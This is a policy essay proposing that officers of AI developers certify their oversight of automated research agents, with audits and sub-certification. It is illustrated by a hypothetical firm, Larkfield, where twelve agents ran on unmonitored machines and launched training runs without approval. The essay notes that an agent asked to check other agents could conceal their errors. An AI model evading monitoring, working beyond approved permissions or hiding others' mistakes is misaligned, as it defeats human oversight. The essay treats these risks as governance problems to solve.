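ARI would protect a developer that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith, and penalise one that knowingly files false statements or fails to keep the required records. This is sensible because a company that faces the same penalty whether or not it corrects an error has little reason to look for one. But an unconditional grace period would let an officer lie and correct the certificate only if someone became suspicious. The protection should apply only if the signers didn't know about the error when they signed and the developer corrects it before the state asks about it.

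ARI also says that no developer should be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. But if Larkfield admits that it broke its framework, it could still owe the full penalty for the breach. A legislature would therefore also need to reduce that penalty for developers that report themselves.

Some changes are too important to wait for the next quarter. ARI would give developers four business days to report a material change in how far they have automated AI research, a rule modelled on the reports that listed companies file between their quarterly accounts. Larkfield might have to file one the first time it let its agents launch training runs without approval.

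### Who can vouch for an agent?

Sub-certification normally relies on people who can describe their own work. Suppose that at Larkfield one agent writes a change to the training code, another reviews it, and a third summarises the week's alerts for the security team. None of these agents can usefully sign a sub-certification. An agent has no career or freedom to lose, and its statement that it stayed within its permissions comes from the same system Larkfield is trying to check. The company can keep the statement as evidence, but a person must take responsibility for it.

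The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes adapting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to AI companies and prohibiting developers from using the idea of AI personhood to shift responsibility onto their systems. An officer could not then defend a false certificate by saying that an AI agent had certified the figures to her.

Each agent therefore needs a human owner. Larkfield could issue credentials only in an employee's name, and put the same name on any agents that the employee's agents start. An owner with 30 agents can't read everything they produce, but she can state what permissions she gave them, which machines she put them on and what she did about their alerts. The team leader who started the twelve agents would have had to sign a statement that all her agents ran on monitored machines, which she knew was false.

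The other statements would come from people who run the systems. The head of computing would certify that the credentials list was complete. The head of security would certify that the monitoring system was working and that agents couldn't edit its logs. An internal auditor would compare the two lists and send the result to the head of safety.

This chain is weakest where agents check other agents. If Larkfield asked an agent to compare the lists, that agent could make the same mistake as the agents it was checking, or conceal one. Larkfield doesn't need to take this risk, because an ordinary program can match 400 names without AI.

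Reading the logs takes more judgement, and an auditor may only have time for a sample. A random sample of 30 of the 400 agents on the credentials list would have about a 61% chance of including at least one of the twelve, and a sample of 100 would have about a 97% chance. A sample drawn from the monitoring system's list would include none of them, because they aren't on it.

### What an independent audit adds

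Everyone in that chain works for Larkfield. An independent audit adds an outsider, and the certificate gives the auditor definite statements to test. *Financial Assurance*, by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), similarly describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has certified.

US auditors can't simply accept those claims. AS 2805, the rule on management representations, requires an auditor to get written statements from management, but those statements can't replace the auditor's own tests. If other evidence contradicts a statement, the auditor must investigate and consider whether management's other statements are reliable. If management refuses to provide the statements, the auditor can't give the company a clean opinion. Under the same approach, Larkfield's auditor would collect the certificate and then get the list of credentials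 directly from the access-control system.

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, outsiders rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. An AAL-1 auditor might test one of Larkfield's models thoroughly without learning how many agents were running.

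At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. This is the level at which auditors would probably find the twelve agents, by interviewing staff and comparing records from different systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. If Larkfield ran a secret group of machines and forged the records, an AAL-4 auditor should catch what an AAL-2 auditor might miss. Until someone develops methods for these higher levels, a signed certificate still has some value even after an audit, because the auditor has to trust management on some points and a signer can be punished for lying about them.

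Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Between yearly audits, an officer could certify each quarter that the auditor's assumptions still hold, for example that every agent runs on monitored machines.

Even a perfect audit of the certificate would not show whether Larkfield's safeguards were good enough. An auditor can confirm that an agent worked for nine hours without human approval, but deciding whether nine hours is too long requires a safety standard. ARI would leave that judgement to the government.

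### Who should choose the auditor?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers who pick their own auditors create a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. This would give them a financial reason to be strict. But an insurer also depends on what the company tells it, and it loses no money on unmonitored agents that never cause a claim.

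ARI would change how auditors get paid. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Government examiners would do all the auditing at first. If enough qualified private auditors emerged, each developer would eventually have one auditor it chose and one the government assigned for each area of risk. This resembles the arrangement that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest, so it has better evidence behind it than most proposals for AI audits.

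### What lawmakers and developers have proposed

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* comes closest to an officer certificate. It argues that AI companies resemble listed companies before 2002, because they know far more than outsiders and report on themselves without independent checks. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls, and would make companies disclose their products' human-like features. Its main examples are harms to chatbot users, including suicides. An internal certificate would need different content, because the twelve agents at Larkfield never spoke to a customer.

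Anthropic has proposed that large developers certify their own compliance with the safety frameworks they publish. Each certificate would cover the whole framework, so its value would depend on how much of the framework someone can check.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill and the main one in Congress, would have outsiders sign instead. It would require developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. An official would have to review each summary, which none of the state laws requires. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier's lead assessor would sign a report, certifying that it was accurate and left out nothing material. The bill's sections on reporting and verification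 don't require any of the developer's officers to sign.

The bill's reporting and verification sections penalise false statements in several documents, including the public reports that accompany a new model, the developer's registration and the report it files after each verifier's assessment. None of these provisions mentions the confidential summary, so a lie in it would probably fall under the general federal law on false statements. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Verifiers who vouch for a developer would therefore face relatively little legal liability, though they could lose their licences. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports about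 catastrophic risk, so states might no longer be able to require an officer's signature.

An opinion article in Accounting Today criticizes the bill for responding to problems only after someone has discovered them. This criticism gives too little credit to the bill's provisions for audits and continuing assessment, but the bill does lack a requirement, included in item 5 of the model certificate, that an executive look for problems before each summary.

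Other proposals also leave out the officer or concern conduct instead of reports:

- In Anthropic's draft federal bill, registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Those laws don't require an officer's signature.
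- Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An officer certificate could form part of that proof.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents whose abilities they knew or should have known about (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). It would punish the failure even if every report had been truthful.

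On September 29, 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties or certification process. The executives made promises about the future, so nobody can check those promises against last quarter's logs. The board committee could still be useful, because a head of safety who disagreed with her chief executive about the certificate could take the dispute there.

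### Scapegoats and reluctant officers

A company could use its head of safety as a scapegoat. If only she signs and an AI agent causes damage, the chief executive can claim to have relied on her expertise. Requiring both to sign makes this harder, especially if the chief executive must also state that the head of safety was given enough staff. This doesn't fully protect junior managers, whom the company could still blame for what they sub-certified. They should certify only facts about their own teams and have the same right to refuse to sign as the executives.

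Good candidates may not want a job that requires signing the certificate. Listed companies still find finance chiefs to sign their accounts, but far more people can run a finance department than can run safety at a frontier developer. A fixed list of checks should reassure careful candidates, and the company can pay their legal costs if they acted honestly. Some will still refuse, which would be a loss if they objected to the personal risk. If they refused because they thought the company would never give them the records they needed, that would be useful information for the state.

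### Lawyers and candid records

If lawyers draft the certificate, they will try to qualify every sentence. "Logged every agent" may become "maintained logging processes reasonably designed to cover relevant agents", which nobody can check. The state can prevent this by fixing the wording and letting companies fill in only the numbers, boxes and schedules. Lawyers would then argue about definitions, such as whether a program that works for ten minutes is an agent. Those disputes are better because the state can settle each one once for every developer.

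A certificate could also make employees less candid in internal records. An engineer who knows that investigators may read her message about missing logs might make a phone call instead. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the difficulties of outside reviews, though they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management. The AI Agent Accountability Act could worsen this problem, because a list of known exceptions might help prove what an executive knew about an agent.

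Automatic logs are less vulnerable to this, since an engineer's caution doesn't change what the access-control system records. A penalty for missing records would also help. But no rule can make people write down vague worries, which are often the earliest warning. The state should therefore avoid treating every written worry as proof that an officer lied.

### Security and cost

A list of unmonitored agents would be valuable to a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open, limiting each reviewer's access and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. Larkfield could send the state only the one-page certificate and keep the detailed schedules on site for inspectors.

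The certificate itself should be fairly cheap. Suppose 40 managers spend four hours each on their statements, five employees spend two weeks each comparing records, and the two signers spend 20 hours each. That comes to 600 hours a quarter, or 2,400 a year. At $200 an hour, the work would cost $480,000 a year, about 0.1% of revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold. By comparison, listed companies spend an average of about 11,800 hours a year complying with Sarbanes-Oxley.

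The first certificate would probably take much longer to prepare than later ones, because some developers may not have a complete list of their agents. Homewood and colleagues note that reviews take longer when information is scattered across departments, and recommend appointing one person to coordinate them. An independent audit would cost still more, but the auditor would have less to do if the developer had already matched its agents to its logs.
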